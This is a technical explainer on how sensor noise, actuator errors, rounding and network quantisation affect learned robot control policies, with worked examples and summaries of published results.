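# Sensor and Actuator Noise in Learning Agents: How Measurement, Rounding and Execution Errors Cause Failures

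## How sensing and acting errors enter an agent

A learning agent is a computer program that chooses actions from sensor data, using a rule produced by training rather than written by a programmer. Such programs steer robot arms, legged robots, drones and some cars. Their sensors measure the world with small errors, and their motors carry out commands with small errors. Engineers loosely call these errors sensor noise and actuator noise, although many of them are not random. Unlike a measuring instrument, an agent acts on its readings, so an error in one reading alters what the agent does and therefore the world that the next reading measures.

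### The loop from state to action

A robot arm reaching for a cup might use an encoder on a joint's shaft to measure the joint's angle as a whole number of ticks, and a camera above the table to locate the cup. ROBOTIS's *XM540-W270-T/R*, a servo that combines a motor, gears, an encoder and a small controller in one housing, could drive such a joint. Its encoder distinguishes 4,096 positions per turn, or one every 0.088°. Its PID controller drives the motor in proportion to the gap between the target angle and the measured one, with corrections based on the gap's accumulated size and its rate of change.

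At time $t$, the arm and the cup are in a true state $s_t$, which includes the joint's angle and speed, the cup's position, and anything else that affects what happens next. The agent receives only an observation $o_t$, here the encoder reading and the camera image. The policy $\pi$ is the learned rule that maps observations to a command $a_t$, such as "go to 30.0°". The hardware carries out a slightly different action $\tilde a_t$, perhaps 29.8°, and the difference $\tilde a_t - a_t$ is the execution error. Together, $s_t$ and $\tilde a_t$ produce the next state $s_{t+1}$, the sensors measure it, and the cycle repeats. This is a closed loop because each action changes what the agent observes next, so an error at one step can affect later observations.

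Real observations mix measured and exact quantities. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control for an Inline Skating Humanoid Robot* (2026), the policy receives 74 numbers at each step, of which 48 are noisy measurements: the direction of gravity relative to the body, the body's turning rate, and the angles and speeds of 21 joints. The other 26 come from the software (the requested velocity, a clock for the gait, and the 21 previous commands) and have no sensor error. However, the previous commands record the angles the policy commanded, which may differ from the angles the joints reached.

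A policy often cannot observe the action that the hardware actually executed, and finding out takes extra work. *Contact-UAN* (2026) compares the recorded knee motion of a running humanoid with a simulator's replay of the same commands from the same starting states. A mismatch shows what the simulator's motor model leaves out. The paper also cautions that having torque data in simulation does not imply reliable torque sensing on the real robot.

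The same error can have little effect or cause many failures, depending on where it enters the control loop. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a simulated arm to test vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. They first added noise to the hand position reported to the model, leaving the motor controller's own reading untouched. Across eight models, the success rate was 0.931 at the middle noise level and 0.932 without noise, although one model, X-VLA, lost about five percentage points when averaged over all noise levels. When they instead added 2 cm of the same kind of noise to the controller's reading for another of the models, success fell from 0.960 to 0.470. The results probably differed because the models located the arm through the camera and hardly used the reported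 position, whereas the controller had only its own reading.

### The standard model: the POMDP

The usual mathematical description of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce it with a robot in an office building that sometimes overshoots its turns and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. A POMDP has six parts, $(S, A, T, R, \Omega, O)$:

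- $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions.
- $T(s, a, s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $R(s, a)$ is the reward, a number that scores action $a$ in state $s$.
- $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations.
- $O(s', a, o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

Sensor errors enter the model through $O$ and execution errors through $T$. If the observation always equals the state, the model reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process, in which an agent needs only the current state to choose well. When observations are imperfect, a policy that uses only the latest observation must, as Kaelbling and colleagues point out, do the same thing in every place that looks the same. They therefore split the agent into a state estimator and a policy. The estimator keeps a belief state, which assigns a probability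 to every possible state given the actions and observations so far, and the policy uses the belief state to choose actions. Many learned policies have no separate estimator and must get whatever memory they need from a window of past observations or from a network with internal memory.

In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, in simulation or on hardware, and receives a reward for each one. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward, $E\left[\sum_t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$.

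In imitation learning, a demonstrator, often a person steering the robot, performs the task while the system records observations and actions. Training then fits the policy to output the demonstrator's action for each recorded observation.

Noise creates a mismatch in both reinforcement learning and imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the true state, but the policy must choose actions from noisy observations. In the imitation set-up of *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026), the human demonstrator sees where the object really is, but the recording stores a noisy reading of its position, so the training data pair a correct action with a slightly wrong observation.

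### One error model for sensors and motors

Most of the errors in a single reading fit into one line. If $x$ is the true value and $y$ the reading, then

$$y = Q\left[(1+g)\,x + b + n\right].$$

The gain error $g$ scales the value by a constant factor, the bias $b$ shifts it by a constant amount, and the measurement noise $n$ varies randomly between readings. $Q$ rounds the result to the nearest value that the digital sensor can represent, and the gap between neighbouring values is the quantisation step. Suppose the joint is at 30°, with a gain error of 1 percent, a bias of 0.2° and a noise value of −0.05°. The value in brackets is then 30.45°, which an encoder with 4,096 positions rounds to 30.41°. The total error is 0.41°, and rounding changes the reading by only 0.04°.

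Yampolsky and Klein (2024), in *Data-Driven Gyroscope Calibration*, use the same formula without the rounding for cheap gyroscopes, the sensors that measure how fast a body turns. For actuators the order changes, since rounding happens when the software hands over the command and the mechanical errors come afterwards:

$$\tilde a = (1+g_a)\,Q_a[a] + b_a + n_a.$$

Each term has ordinary physical causes.

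| Term | Joint encoder | Camera | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain error | unequal amplifier gains | wrong focal length in the software | supply voltage, hot windings |
| Bias | zero point a few ticks off | knocked or badly calibrated mount | friction, gravity load |
| Random noise | thermal noise in the electronics | photon noise, thermal noise | uneven friction, torque ripple |
| Rounding | ticks per turn | pixel size, brightness levels | smallest command step |

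Photon noise exists because light arrives in separate particles. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average varies by about 100 from picture to picture, or 1 percent. In dim light, with an average of 100 photons, it varies by about 10 percent. The encoder's bias comes from calibration. Servo encoders count ticks from a fixed mechanical zero, which may differ from the joint's zero, so somebody has to measure the offset for each joint. *Analytic Bipedal Walking with Fused Angles and Corrective Actions* (2020) describes how to do this by placing the robot in a known pose. Any mistake in that pose stays in every later reading. *Compensation of Rotary Encoders Using Fourier Expansion-Back Propagation Neural Network* reports that temperature also adds to the angle error. Temperature changes during a working day, so it can turn a bias into drift.

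On the motor side, the ROBOTIS servo has a stall torque (the most turning force it can exert when blocked) of 10.0 newton-metres at 11.1 volts and 10.6 at 12.0 volts. If the software sets the motor's drive directly, without feedback on the angle, the same command produces about 6 percent more torque at the higher voltage, which is a gain error. A position controller would correct much of this error, though friction can still leave the joint short of its target.

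The formula is an approximation, and some familiar faults do not fit it. *A Novel Diagnosis Method for a Hall Plates-Based Rotary Encoder* lists misalignment and non-linearity alongside the offset, gain, noise and rounding errors of a magnetic encoder. *Self-Calibratable Absolute Modular Rotary Encoder* describes how the error rises and falls once per turn when the disc of an optical encoder sits slightly off-centre, so no single value of $b$ or $g$ can match it. Play in the gears does not fit the formula either. The ROBOTIS servo has 0.25° of play, nearly three encoder ticks, and the joint's resting position within that gap depends on which way it was last pushed. At the end of a half-metre arm, 0.25° is about 2 mm.

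Researchers also simulate noise in ways that differ from the formula, which makes their results hard to compare. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) simulates sensor noise by adding a random number to each of 64 laser range readings, and actuation noise by sometimes replacing the chosen action with a completely random one. The actuation noise did more damage. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the opposite for simulated walking and running tasks, where mild observation noise during training already hurt performance badly and action noise mattered only at higher levels. According to the paper, the two magnitudes are not comparable, because the body's dynamics partly absorb an action error before it reaches the next state. Replacing an action outright is also much harsher than nudging it, so neither ranking should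 count as a general fact about sensors and motors.

### Random error against bias

Whether an error is random or constant matters more for the remedy than its size does. Suppose the camera measures the cup's position with random noise of 1 cm (the standard deviation, $\sigma$) and a bias of 0.5 cm. If the agent averages $N$ independent readings of a cup that stands still, the typical error (root mean square) is

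$$\sqrt{b^2 + \sigma^2/N}.$$

Suppose a sensor's readings have a random error of 1 cm and a bias of 0.5 cm. The total error (root mean square) of one reading is about 1.12 cm. Averaging 100 readings reduces the random error to 0.1 cm but leaves the bias unchanged, so the total error is about 0.51 cm. Averaging 10,000 readings only reduces it to 0.50 cm, because nearly all the remaining error is bias.

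Averaging reduces random error less when the readings are positively correlated. If every pair of the 100 readings has a correlation of 0.1, for example because they share a flickering lamp, the random part falls only to 0.33 cm. Averaging also takes time, and at 20 readings per second, a moving cup changes position during the five seconds needed for 100 readings. Averaging does not remove rounding error from a noiseless sensor at rest, because the sensor returns the same rounded number every time.

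Removing a sensor's bias requires comparing its readings with a known value. Yampolsky and Klein describe the standard method for a gyroscope. A turntable spins the sensor at a known rate (78° per second in their experiment), first facing up and then facing down, which reverses the sign of the true rotation but not of the bias. Averaging each recording suppresses the noise. Half the sum of the two averages is the bias, and comparing half their difference with the known rate gives the gain error. They needed about 70 seconds per recording before the estimates settled. Calibration matters because robot software adds up the turning rate to get a heading, so an uncorrected bias of 2° per second, which is within the data sheet's range for their sensor, puts the heading off by 20° after ten seconds.

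A calibration can be no more accurate than its reference. *Robot joint characterisation and control using a magneto-optical rotary encoder* (2025) reports errors of 0.2° to 1.0° for an encoder in a 3D-printed arm joint, but the protractor used for comparison had an error of about ±1.0°, so the comparison could not rule out a bias of half a degree.

Sometimes a bias does no harm. If one camera measures the positions of both the gripper and the cup, and shifts both by the same 0.5 cm, the distance between them is still right. The bias causes an error when the agent combines the camera's cup position with the gripper position from the encoder.

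In a POMDP, it is better to treat an unknown bias as a hidden part of the state than as a fresh random draw from $O$. *Effect of Carouseling on Angular Rate Sensor Error Processes* (2013) models bias this way, with $b_t = b_{t-1}$, alongside white noise whose samples are independent. An agent with memory can then, in principle, learn the bias from a history of readings, provided that the history contains enough information to identify it.

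### Noise and its neighbours

An agent can lack information even with perfect sensors. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of four squares in a row, with the goal in the third. The agent can tell without error whether it is on the goal, but the other three squares look identical. Its moves succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise go the opposite way. The agent is equally likely to start on any of the three non-goal squares. If it moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities that it is on squares one, two and four become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second move east, still without seeing the goal, they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent learned this by moving; averaging repeated observations from the same square would not have helped, because they contained no measurement noise.

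Process noise is randomness in the world itself. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, write the distinction as two equations for a linear system:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + B_w w_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t + v_t.$$

$x_t$ stands for the whole state, $u_t$ for the command and $y_t$ for the readings, while the matrices describe the machine. The process noise $w_t$ moves the state, and the measurement noise $v_t$ alters only the reading. If a picture shows a cup 1 cm from where it was, the agent can't tell from that picture alone which kind of noise caused the change. If someone bumped the table and the cup slid, every later picture will show it in its new place, and the agent should respond. If the measurement was off, the next picture will probably be better, and the agent should mostly ignore the change.

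A motor that carries out $u_t + e_t$ instead of $u_t$ adds $B e_t$ to the next state, so random execution error acts as another source of process noise. An engineer can reduce this noise by replacing a bad motor, unlike the noise from people bumping tables. Measurement noise affects the state only through the policy, so it does not appear in the first equation. With the rule $u_t = -K y_t$, the term $-BK v_t$ enters the next state, and a policy that reacts more strongly to its readings (a larger $K$) lets in more of the noise.

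A deliberate attack differs from all of these because someone chooses the error. Thermal noise in a camera is unrelated to the policy's weak points, and across thousands of pixels it rarely produces the combination of errors that would do the most damage. An attacker searches for that combination, so a policy that tolerates a given amount of random noise may still fail under a much smaller attack.

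## Rounding errors in sensors, actuators and networks

Unlike thermal noise, which is random, a rounding error is completely determined by the true value. Engineers often treat it as random noise anyway, because this makes the arithmetic much simpler and the answer is often close enough. Rounding affects sensor readings and motor commands, and it also affects the policy itself when its neural network runs on a small chip.

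### The size of a rounding error

A sensor with quantisation step $\Delta$ that rounds to the nearest multiple of $\Delta$ makes an error $e$ between $-\Delta/2$ and $\Delta/2$. If every error in that range is equally likely, the mean error is zero and the variance is

$$\int_{-\Delta/2}^{\Delta/2} \frac{e^2}{\Delta}\,de = \frac{\Delta^2}{12}.$$

The typical error (root mean square) is the square root of this variance, about 0.29 of a step. A sensor that covers a range $R$ with $b$ bits has $2^b$ levels and a step of $R/2^b$, so each extra bit halves the typical error. Some converters always round down, which leaves the variance unchanged but adds a bias of half a step.

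The assumption of equally likely errors works well when the value crosses many steps and doesn't fall much more often at some places within a step than at others. A swinging arm joint usually meets these conditions. A joint at rest doesn't, and its constant error acts as a bias. A joint that rocks slowly back and forth by a few steps repeats the same series of errors every cycle, so averaging over many cycles helps much less than the noise formula predicts.

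Dither is noise that an engineer adds on purpose before rounding. If the true angle lies 0.3 of a step above a tick, plain rounding leaves an error of 0.3 of a step, which averaging cannot remove. If the engineer adds a new random number between minus half a step and plus half a step before each rounding, the reading moves up to the next tick 30 percent of the time, so the average of many readings approaches the true value. The typical error of a single reading rises to 0.46 of a step, but the average of 100 readings has a typical error of only 0.046 of a step.

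A sensor's own noise can also reduce rounding bias. With Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is half a rounding step, long averaging leaves a bias of at most about 0.2 percent of a step. The averaged reading from a slightly noisy sensor can therefore be more accurate than that from a noiseless one with the same step, provided that the measured quantity stays constant for long enough. Noise that enters after rounding does not reduce the bias.

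All of this applies only inside the sensor's range. Beyond that range the sensor saturates and returns its largest value whatever the true one is, so the error has no upper limit. With a fixed number of bits, a wider range means a coarser step. A 10-bit gyroscope that covers ±250° per second has a step of about 0.5° per second, and one that covers ±2,000° per second has a step of about 3.9° per second. If a falling robot turns at 400° per second, the finer sensor is wrong by 150° per second and the coarser one by no more than about 2° per second.

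### Joint speed from a joint encoder

The ROBOTIS servo's encoder divides a turn into 4,096 counts, so its step is $2\pi/4096 = 0.00153$ radians. The typical rounding error is 0.00044 radians, or about 0.2 mm at the end of a half-metre arm, which rarely matters for picking up a cup.

The same step causes much more trouble in the joint's speed. The simplest estimate of speed subtracts the previous reading from the latest one and divides by the time between them:

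$$\hat v_t = \frac{y_t - y_{t-1}}{T}.$$

At 1,000 readings per second, a difference of one count becomes $0.00153/0.001 = 1.53$ radians per second, so the estimate can only be 0, ±1.53, ±3.07 and so on. A joint turning steadily at 0.5 radians per second moves about a third of a count between readings, so the estimate is zero about two-thirds of the time and 1.53 otherwise. The average is right, but the typical error is 0.72 radians per second, which is more than the speed itself. Even a joint at rest can produce large false speeds if it sits on the boundary between two counts, where slight vibration flips the reading back and forth.

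Reading the encoder more often makes the jumps in the speed estimate bigger, because the same count is divided by a shorter time. At 10,000 readings per second, a change of one count adds 15.3 radians per second to the estimate. Taking the difference over 10 milliseconds reduces this to 0.153 radians per second, but the estimate is then about 5 milliseconds out of date. Filters that smooth the speed also add delay as they reduce noise.

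A controller that reacts to speed passes the jumps on to the motor. If it applies 0.5 newton-metres of damping for each radian per second, one count changes the requested torque by 0.77 newton-metres, about 7 percent of the servo's stall torque.

Commands are also rounded to fixed steps. Suppose a policy moves the joint in small increments, and the target angle has the same 0.088° step as the encoder. An increment of 0.04° is less than half a step. If the software adds it to the last rounded target and rounds again, the target never moves, however often the policy repeats the command. If the software keeps the running total in full precision and rounds only the number it sends, the target advances by one step roughly every two commands.

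### Rounding in a closed loop

A small example shows what happens when an agent acts on rounded readings. Let $x$ be the lean of a balancing robot in degrees. Without control, the lean grows by a factor $a$ at each step, and the policy can add a correction $u$:

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t, \qquad u_t = -a\,Q(x_t).$$

With an exact reading, this correction would bring the lean to zero in a single step. With a rounded reading $Q(x_t)$, the next lean is

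$$x_{t+1} = a\left(x_t - Q(x_t)\right),$$

which is $a$ times the rounding error, apart from its sign. It can't exceed $|a|\Delta/2$, so feedback prevents the errors from piling up, but the lean need not settle at zero. The following run uses $a = 1.5$ and a step of 1°, so the limit is 0.75°.

| Step | True lean | Rounded reading | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10° | 0° | 0° |
| 1 | 0.15° | 0° | 0° |
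| 2 | 0.23° | 0° | 0° |
| 3 | 0.34° | 0° | 0° |
| 4 | 0.51° | 1° | −1.5° |
| 5 | −0.74° | −1° | +1.5° |
| 6 | 0.39° | 0° | 0° |
| 7 | 0.58° | 1° | −1.5° |
| 8 | −0.62° | −1° | +1.5° |

While the lean is below half a degree, the reading is zero and the policy makes no correction, so the lean grows. Once the reading changes to 1°, the policy corrects for a full degree and overshoots. If $|a|$ were below 1, this problem would disappear because small leans would die out by themselves.

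A lean that starts at exactly 0.6° would alternate between 0.6° and −0.6° forever. A repeating motion that an isolated loop sustains by itself is commonly called a limit cycle. Here, almost any other starting lean gives an irregular motion instead. If two starting leans differ by 0.001°, the difference grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step as long as their readings agree, and reaches 0.13° after 12 steps.

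Delchamps (1990), in *Stabilizing a linear system with quantized state feedback*, proved that ordinary linear feedback of rounded measurements makes an unstable system behave chaotically. He also showed that no control strategy makes every trajectory approach zero. If the system is not too unstable, however, some strategies can bring the state as close to zero as desired and keep it there for a long time, which is usually good enough for a robot that only has to stay upright.

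Stable machines can also develop limit cycles, for example when the integral part of a PID controller accumulates error over time. If the target is 30.00° and the two nearest encoder values are 29.97° and 30.06°, the measured error is never zero. While the reading is 29.97°, the accumulated error grows until the motor pushes the joint far enough to change the reading to 30.06°. The error then accumulates in the other direction until the joint moves back. The joint keeps moving between the two values and spends about twice as long at the nearer one. Moving the target to the nearest encoder value or ignoring errors smaller than one encoder step stops the cycle.

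### How few bits can control an unstable system

The balancing example also leads to a limit on how coarse the readings can be. Suppose the controller knows only that the state lies somewhere in an interval of width $W$. The sensor divides the interval into $N$ equal parts and reports which part contains the state, which reduces the uncertainty to $W/N$. A correction can shift this smaller interval but cannot shrink it, and the system's own motion stretches it by $|a|$. At the next step its width is therefore

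$$W_{t+1} = \frac{|a|}{N}\,W_t.$$

The uncertainty stays bounded only if $N \ge |a|$, so the sensor must deliver at least $\log_2 |a|$ bits per step. For $a = 1.5$ that is 0.58 bits, and two levels are enough. For $a = 5$ it is 2.32 bits, which requires five levels.

With two levels and $a = 1.5$, the width shrinks by a quarter at each step and falls to 6 percent of its original value after ten steps. This convergence is compatible with Delchamps's result because his sensor has a fixed step, while this one divides a shrinking interval. A practical version first widens its range until the range contains the state, then narrows it as the controller brings the state closer to zero.

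The minimum rate prevents escape but is not enough for good control. If outside disturbances widen the interval by $d$ at every step, its width settles at $d/(1-|a|/N)$. For $a = 1.5$, this is $4d$ with two levels and $1.1d$ with 16.

Nair and Evans (2005), in *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates*, extended the limit from systems without disturbances to systems with random ones. A system with several directions of motion has a growth factor $\lambda_i$ for each direction, and the data rate must exceed

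$$\sum_{|\lambda_i| > 1} \log_2 |\lambda_i| \quad \text{bits per step.}$$

The data-rate theorem gives the minimum number of bits per second a controller must receive to keep a system stable. Directions in which errors shrink on their own add nothing to this minimum. The theorem covers every way of encoding the readings and choosing the corrections, so better training can't let a policy work with fewer bits.

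Random disturbances also make saturation dangerous. Suppose the balancing robot's sensor reads at most 10° and the policy still uses $u = -aQ(x)$. If the true lean $x$ is more than 30°, the next lean is $1.5(x - 10)$, which is larger than $x$, and the robot falls. Gaussian disturbances have no maximum size, so with any fixed sensor range they will eventually push the robot too far to recover. An encoder that can rescale its range avoids this limit, but a real motor's maximum torque imposes another.

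Messages also take time to travel. Wong and Brockett (1999), in *Systems with Finite Communication Bandwidth Constraints—II*, analysed a machine that sends a coded measurement to a remote controller and waits for a coded reply. In one dimension, the state obeys $\dot x = ax + bu$ with $a > 0$, and each symbol, drawn from an alphabet of $D$ symbols, takes $\delta$ seconds to send. Even the shortest exchange needs one symbol in each direction, during which the state grows by a factor of $e^{2a\delta}$. If both directions use the same set of code words and the controller reacts only to the latest message, control is possible exactly when

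$$e^{2a\delta} \le D.$$

With $a = 1$ per second and binary symbols, control is possible only if each symbol takes at most 0.35 seconds. "Possible" here means something weaker than convergence to zero, because the machine always runs uncontrolled until the first reply arrives. Wong and Brockett call a system containable if, for any region around zero, some coding and control rule keeps every trajectory that starts close enough to zero inside that region forever.

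The levels don't have to be evenly spaced, because the agent needs high precision only near zero. *Stabilization of linear systems with limited information* proves that the coarsest quantiser that can stabilise a linear system with one input has logarithmic steps, which grow in proportion to the distance from zero. Stabilising here means that a quadratic measure of the state's distance from zero shrinks at every step. For the robot with $a = 1.5$, neighbouring levels can differ by almost a factor of five. A reading of 1° could stand for any lean between about 0.6° and 3°, and each correction would still bring the robot closer to upright.

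These limits rarely matter for a robot with its own wired sensors. If the lean doubles every 0.2 seconds, the theorem requires just over 5 bits per second, while a 12-bit encoder read 1,000 times a second delivers 12,000. The jumps in estimated speed are far more likely to cause problems. The limits matter more for machines that share a slow radio link.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Jointly Optimal Coding and Control Policies*, Hubbard, Cregg and Yüksel (2024) let a learning algorithm choose the rounding for such links along with the actions. At each step, the algorithm uses the probabilities of the possible states, given the messages so far, to pick a rule for rounding the next measurement (a quantiser) and a rule for acting on the result. Storing these probabilities exactly is impractical, so the algorithm either rounds them or uses a window of recent messages and actions instead. They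 prove that both versions come close to the best possible performance under certain conditions. Their main results are for systems with a finite number of states, so they do not directly apply to a robot with continuous angles.

### Rounding inside the policy network

A policy network has several layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights and adds up the products. The values passed between layers are called activations. Computers usually store weights and activations as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which researchers call full precision. The gaps between neighbouring floating-point numbers are extremely small and grow roughly in proportion to the numbers themselves. An 8-bit integer can take only 256 values, but it uses a quarter of the memory and needs much simpler circuits.

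A common rule for rounding a number $x$ to $b$ bits is

$$\hat x = \frac{s}{q}\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{q\,x}{s}\right),\,-q,\;q-1\right), \qquad q = 2^{b-1},$$

where $s$ sets the range and "clip" replaces any value outside the limits with the nearest limit. With 3 bits and $s = 1$, the possible values are the multiples of 0.25 from −1 to 0.75. The rule rounds 0.6 to 0.5, and it turns 0.9 into 0.75 because of saturation.

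Post-training quantisation applies this rule to a finished network. Quantisation-aware training applies it during training, so that the weights can adapt to the rounding. Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would alter the output, but a rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its slope is zero and gives no guide to the adjustment. The usual remedy, the straight-through estimator, rounds when computing the output but treats the rounding as a straight line of slope one when computing the adjustment.

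*QUARL* (Lam, Chitlangia and colleagues, 2019) was an early broad test of rounding on Atari games and simulated control tasks. Rounding finished policies to 8 bits usually changed the return, which is the total reward in an episode, only a little. On a simulated two-legged walker, for example, policies from one training method scored 2,274 before rounding and 2,268 after. This result wasn't obvious in advance, because rounding errors could build up in a closed loop in a way that they don't in image recognition. However, many training methods add random noise to the actions for exploration, which could make policies tolerant of small errors.

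Some policies lost much more than the average. The score of a Breakout policy trained with DQN fell from 214 to 78, while policies trained with two other methods lost only about 8 percent on the same game. Lam and colleagues attribute the good results to weights that lie in a narrow range, which 256 levels can represent finely. They also tested three drone navigation policies, whose success rates fell from 60 to 45 percent, from 74 to 60 percent and from 86 to 75 percent. The largest ran almost 19 times faster on a small computer after rounding, because it then fitted into memory. Quantisation-aware training generally preserved returns down to 5 or 6 bits.

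Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware*, used much lower precision. They trained ten policies for each setting on five simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, using quantisation-aware training from the start. For each task, they looked for the smallest network that still performed as well as the full-precision networks, which had 256 units in each hidden layer.

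| Task | Full-precision return | Hidden units | Bits for weights and activations | Bits for inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 6,300 ± 500 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| Walker2d | 5,000 ± 400 | 128 | 2 | 3 |
| Ant | 5,100 ± 900 | 64 | 2 | 3 |
| HalfCheetah | 11,100 ± 1,200 | 256 | 3 | 8 |
| Hopper | 2,700 ± 700 | 16 | 2 | 6 |

A "match" means that the average return lies within one standard deviation of the full-precision average. This criterion is loose for Hopper, where a policy could lose a quarter of its return and still pass. Even so, it is striking that policies can meet it with weights limited to four or eight possible values.

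The inputs usually needed more bits than the rest of the network. On HalfCheetah, the return began to fall once the inputs had 5 bits or fewer. Kresse and Lampert suggest that coarse inputs merge sensor readings that require different actions, and that no later layer can separate them. Inside the network, many units carry overlapping information, so errors in single units matter less. Rounding the outputs made almost no difference until they were down to 2 bits.

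Other experiments were less favourable. Kresse and Lampert cite a later version of *QUARL*, by Krishnan and colleagues (2022), which reported large losses on HalfCheetah and Walker2d at 4 or 5 bits and below. Those networks were trained with rounding only from the halfway point, which may explain part of the difference. They also cite Lu and colleagues (2024), who found 8-bit policies worse than full-precision ones on MuJoCo tasks, and Gil and colleagues (2021), whose policy for a real inverted pendulum kept most of its return with 4-bit weights but not with 3-bit ones. The number of bits a policy needs therefore depends on the task and the training procedure.

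Rounding can also help the closed loop, because a smaller network runs faster. Liu, Viswanadha and colleagues (2025), in *Control of Microrobots with Reinforcement Learning under On-Device Compute Constraints*, trained a walking policy for a four-legged robot less than a centimetre long. They ran the policy on the 5 MHz chip intended for the robot, while a desktop computer simulated the body and paused until the chip returned each action. Using 8-bit numbers instead of full precision shrank the network from 205 to 51 kilobytes and raised the chip's maximum speed from about 5 to about 48 actions per second.

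At requested walking speeds of 50 to 100 mm per second, the 8-bit policy was off by 4.5 mm per second, compared with 1.3 for a full-precision policy running at 120 actions per second. The two policies differed in both precision and update rate, but a third configuration helps separate the effects. It used coarser rounding, with a much lower ratio of signal to rounding noise (29.9 against 46.6), and ran slightly faster, at 53 actions per second. Its error was 4.8 mm per second. Since much coarser rounding made so little difference, the slower updates probably caused most of the added error. Liu and colleagues had no finished microrobot to test, so the result covers a real chip but only a simulated body.

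### Rounding as protection against noise

When a policy rounds its inputs, small measurement noise often doesn't change the rounded value. Kresse and Lampert tested whether this makes policies more robust. They rescaled every input to a standard deviation of about 1 and added independent Gaussian noise with standard deviations of up to 0.5. At the higher noise levels, the quantised policies matched or outperformed the full-precision ones on all five tasks.

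They offer two untested explanations. One is that rounding filters out small noise, while the jumps between neighbouring levels force training to find a policy that behaves steadily across them. The other is that rounding makes the training updates noisier, which discourages the network from relying on fine detail. A third possible explanation is network size, because on four of the five tasks the quantised network had fewer units than the full-precision one, and a smaller network may react less sharply to its inputs. Testing a full-precision network of the same size would have separated the effect of rounding from that of size.

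The filtering explanation has a limit. Suppose noise shifts an input by $\epsilon$, which is smaller than the rounding step $\Delta$, and the input is equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding boundaries. The rounded value changes with probability $|\epsilon|/\Delta$, and when it changes, it jumps by a whole step. The average size of the change is therefore $|\epsilon|$, the same as without rounding, but the mean square change rises from $\epsilon^2$ to $|\epsilon|\Delta$. Rounding thus replaces many small disturbances with fewer, larger ones. If it improves robustness, this is probably because training has adapted the policy to those jumps, or because the inputs tend to stay away from the boundaries.

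Vector quantisation rounds all the inputs together instead of one at a time. In *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kang and colleagues (2024) used the K-means algorithm to sort training observations into between 100,000 and 500,000 clusters. The policy then receives the centre of the nearest cluster instead of the actual observation, both in training and in use. They compared this with ordinary rounding of each input and with an unmodified policy. Most of their tests concern deliberate attacks, but one used random noise, with each input drawn uniformly from a fixed range around its true value. The table gives the average return with and without this noise.

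| Task | Largest noise | Unmodified policy | Each input rounded | Vector quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.15 | 6,859 → 5,637 | 6,543 → 5,445 | 4,785 → 4,737 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,476 → 2,967 | 3,516 → 3,015 | 3,253 → 3,123 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 6,242 → 6,067 | 6,266 → 6,243 | 5,455 → 5,298 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 0.3 | 1,000 → 916 | 1,000 → 1,000 | 1,000 → 1,000 |
| Reacher | 1.0 | −3.7 → −7.8 | −3.8 → −7.0 | −4.5 → −7.6 |

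On Ant, vector quantisation almost removed the effect of the noise, but it reduced the return without noise by 30 percent, and the unmodified policy still scored higher both with and without noise. The unmodified policy also scored higher in both conditions on Walker2d, where the noise reduced its return only slightly. On Hopper, vector quantisation scored slightly higher under noise, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

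The return on Ant is probably lower because Ant has 111 inputs, too many dimensions for 500,000 centres to cover finely. The nearest centre is therefore often some way from the true observation. This distance keeps small noise from affecting the policy, but it also removes detail that the policy needs. Luu and colleagues likewise attribute the lower return to lost information.

Rounding each input separately lowered the return less on Ant but gave no protection against noise there. The noise reached 0.15 in either direction and the rounding step was 0.05, so the noise regularly pushed inputs across several levels. On Walker2d and Hopper, the step was twice the largest noise. With rounding, the return barely fell on Walker2d but fell by 14 percent on Hopper, so a step wider than the noise does not guarantee protection.

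## How noisy readings change decisions

An error in an observation does harm only if it changes what the agent does. If a policy outputs a continuous command, such as a motor torque, a slightly wrong reading usually changes the command slightly. If a policy picks one of several separate actions, such as braking or not braking, it picks either the same action it would have picked without the error or a completely different one.

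### Continuous commands

Suppose a policy sets the torque of an arm joint from two readings, the distance to a cup and the speed of the joint. Around the current readings, it adds 0.2 newton-metres for each extra centimetre of distance and takes away 0.5 for each extra radian per second of speed. The Jacobian $J$ is the table of all such sensitivities, with one row per command and one column per reading. If the observation $o$ contains a small error $\epsilon$, the command changes by about

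$$\pi(o+\epsilon) - \pi(o) \approx J\epsilon, \qquad J_{ij} = \frac{\partial \pi_i}{\partial o_j}.$$

A camera error of 1 cm therefore changes the torque by 0.2 newton-metres. The typical error in the crude speed estimate from the servo's encoder, 0.72 radians per second, changes it by 0.36 newton-metres. If the two errors are independent, their squares add, and the typical torque error is $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.36^2} = 0.41$ newton-metres. A bias in a reading pushes the torque in the same direction at every step as long as the sensitivities stay the same.

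*CMR* (2026), which concerns humanoid robots on rough ground, uses a worst-case version of the rule. If the Jacobian scales an error by at most a factor of $M$, and observation errors are at most $\delta_{\max}$, the action error in a given state is at most $M\delta_{\max}$.

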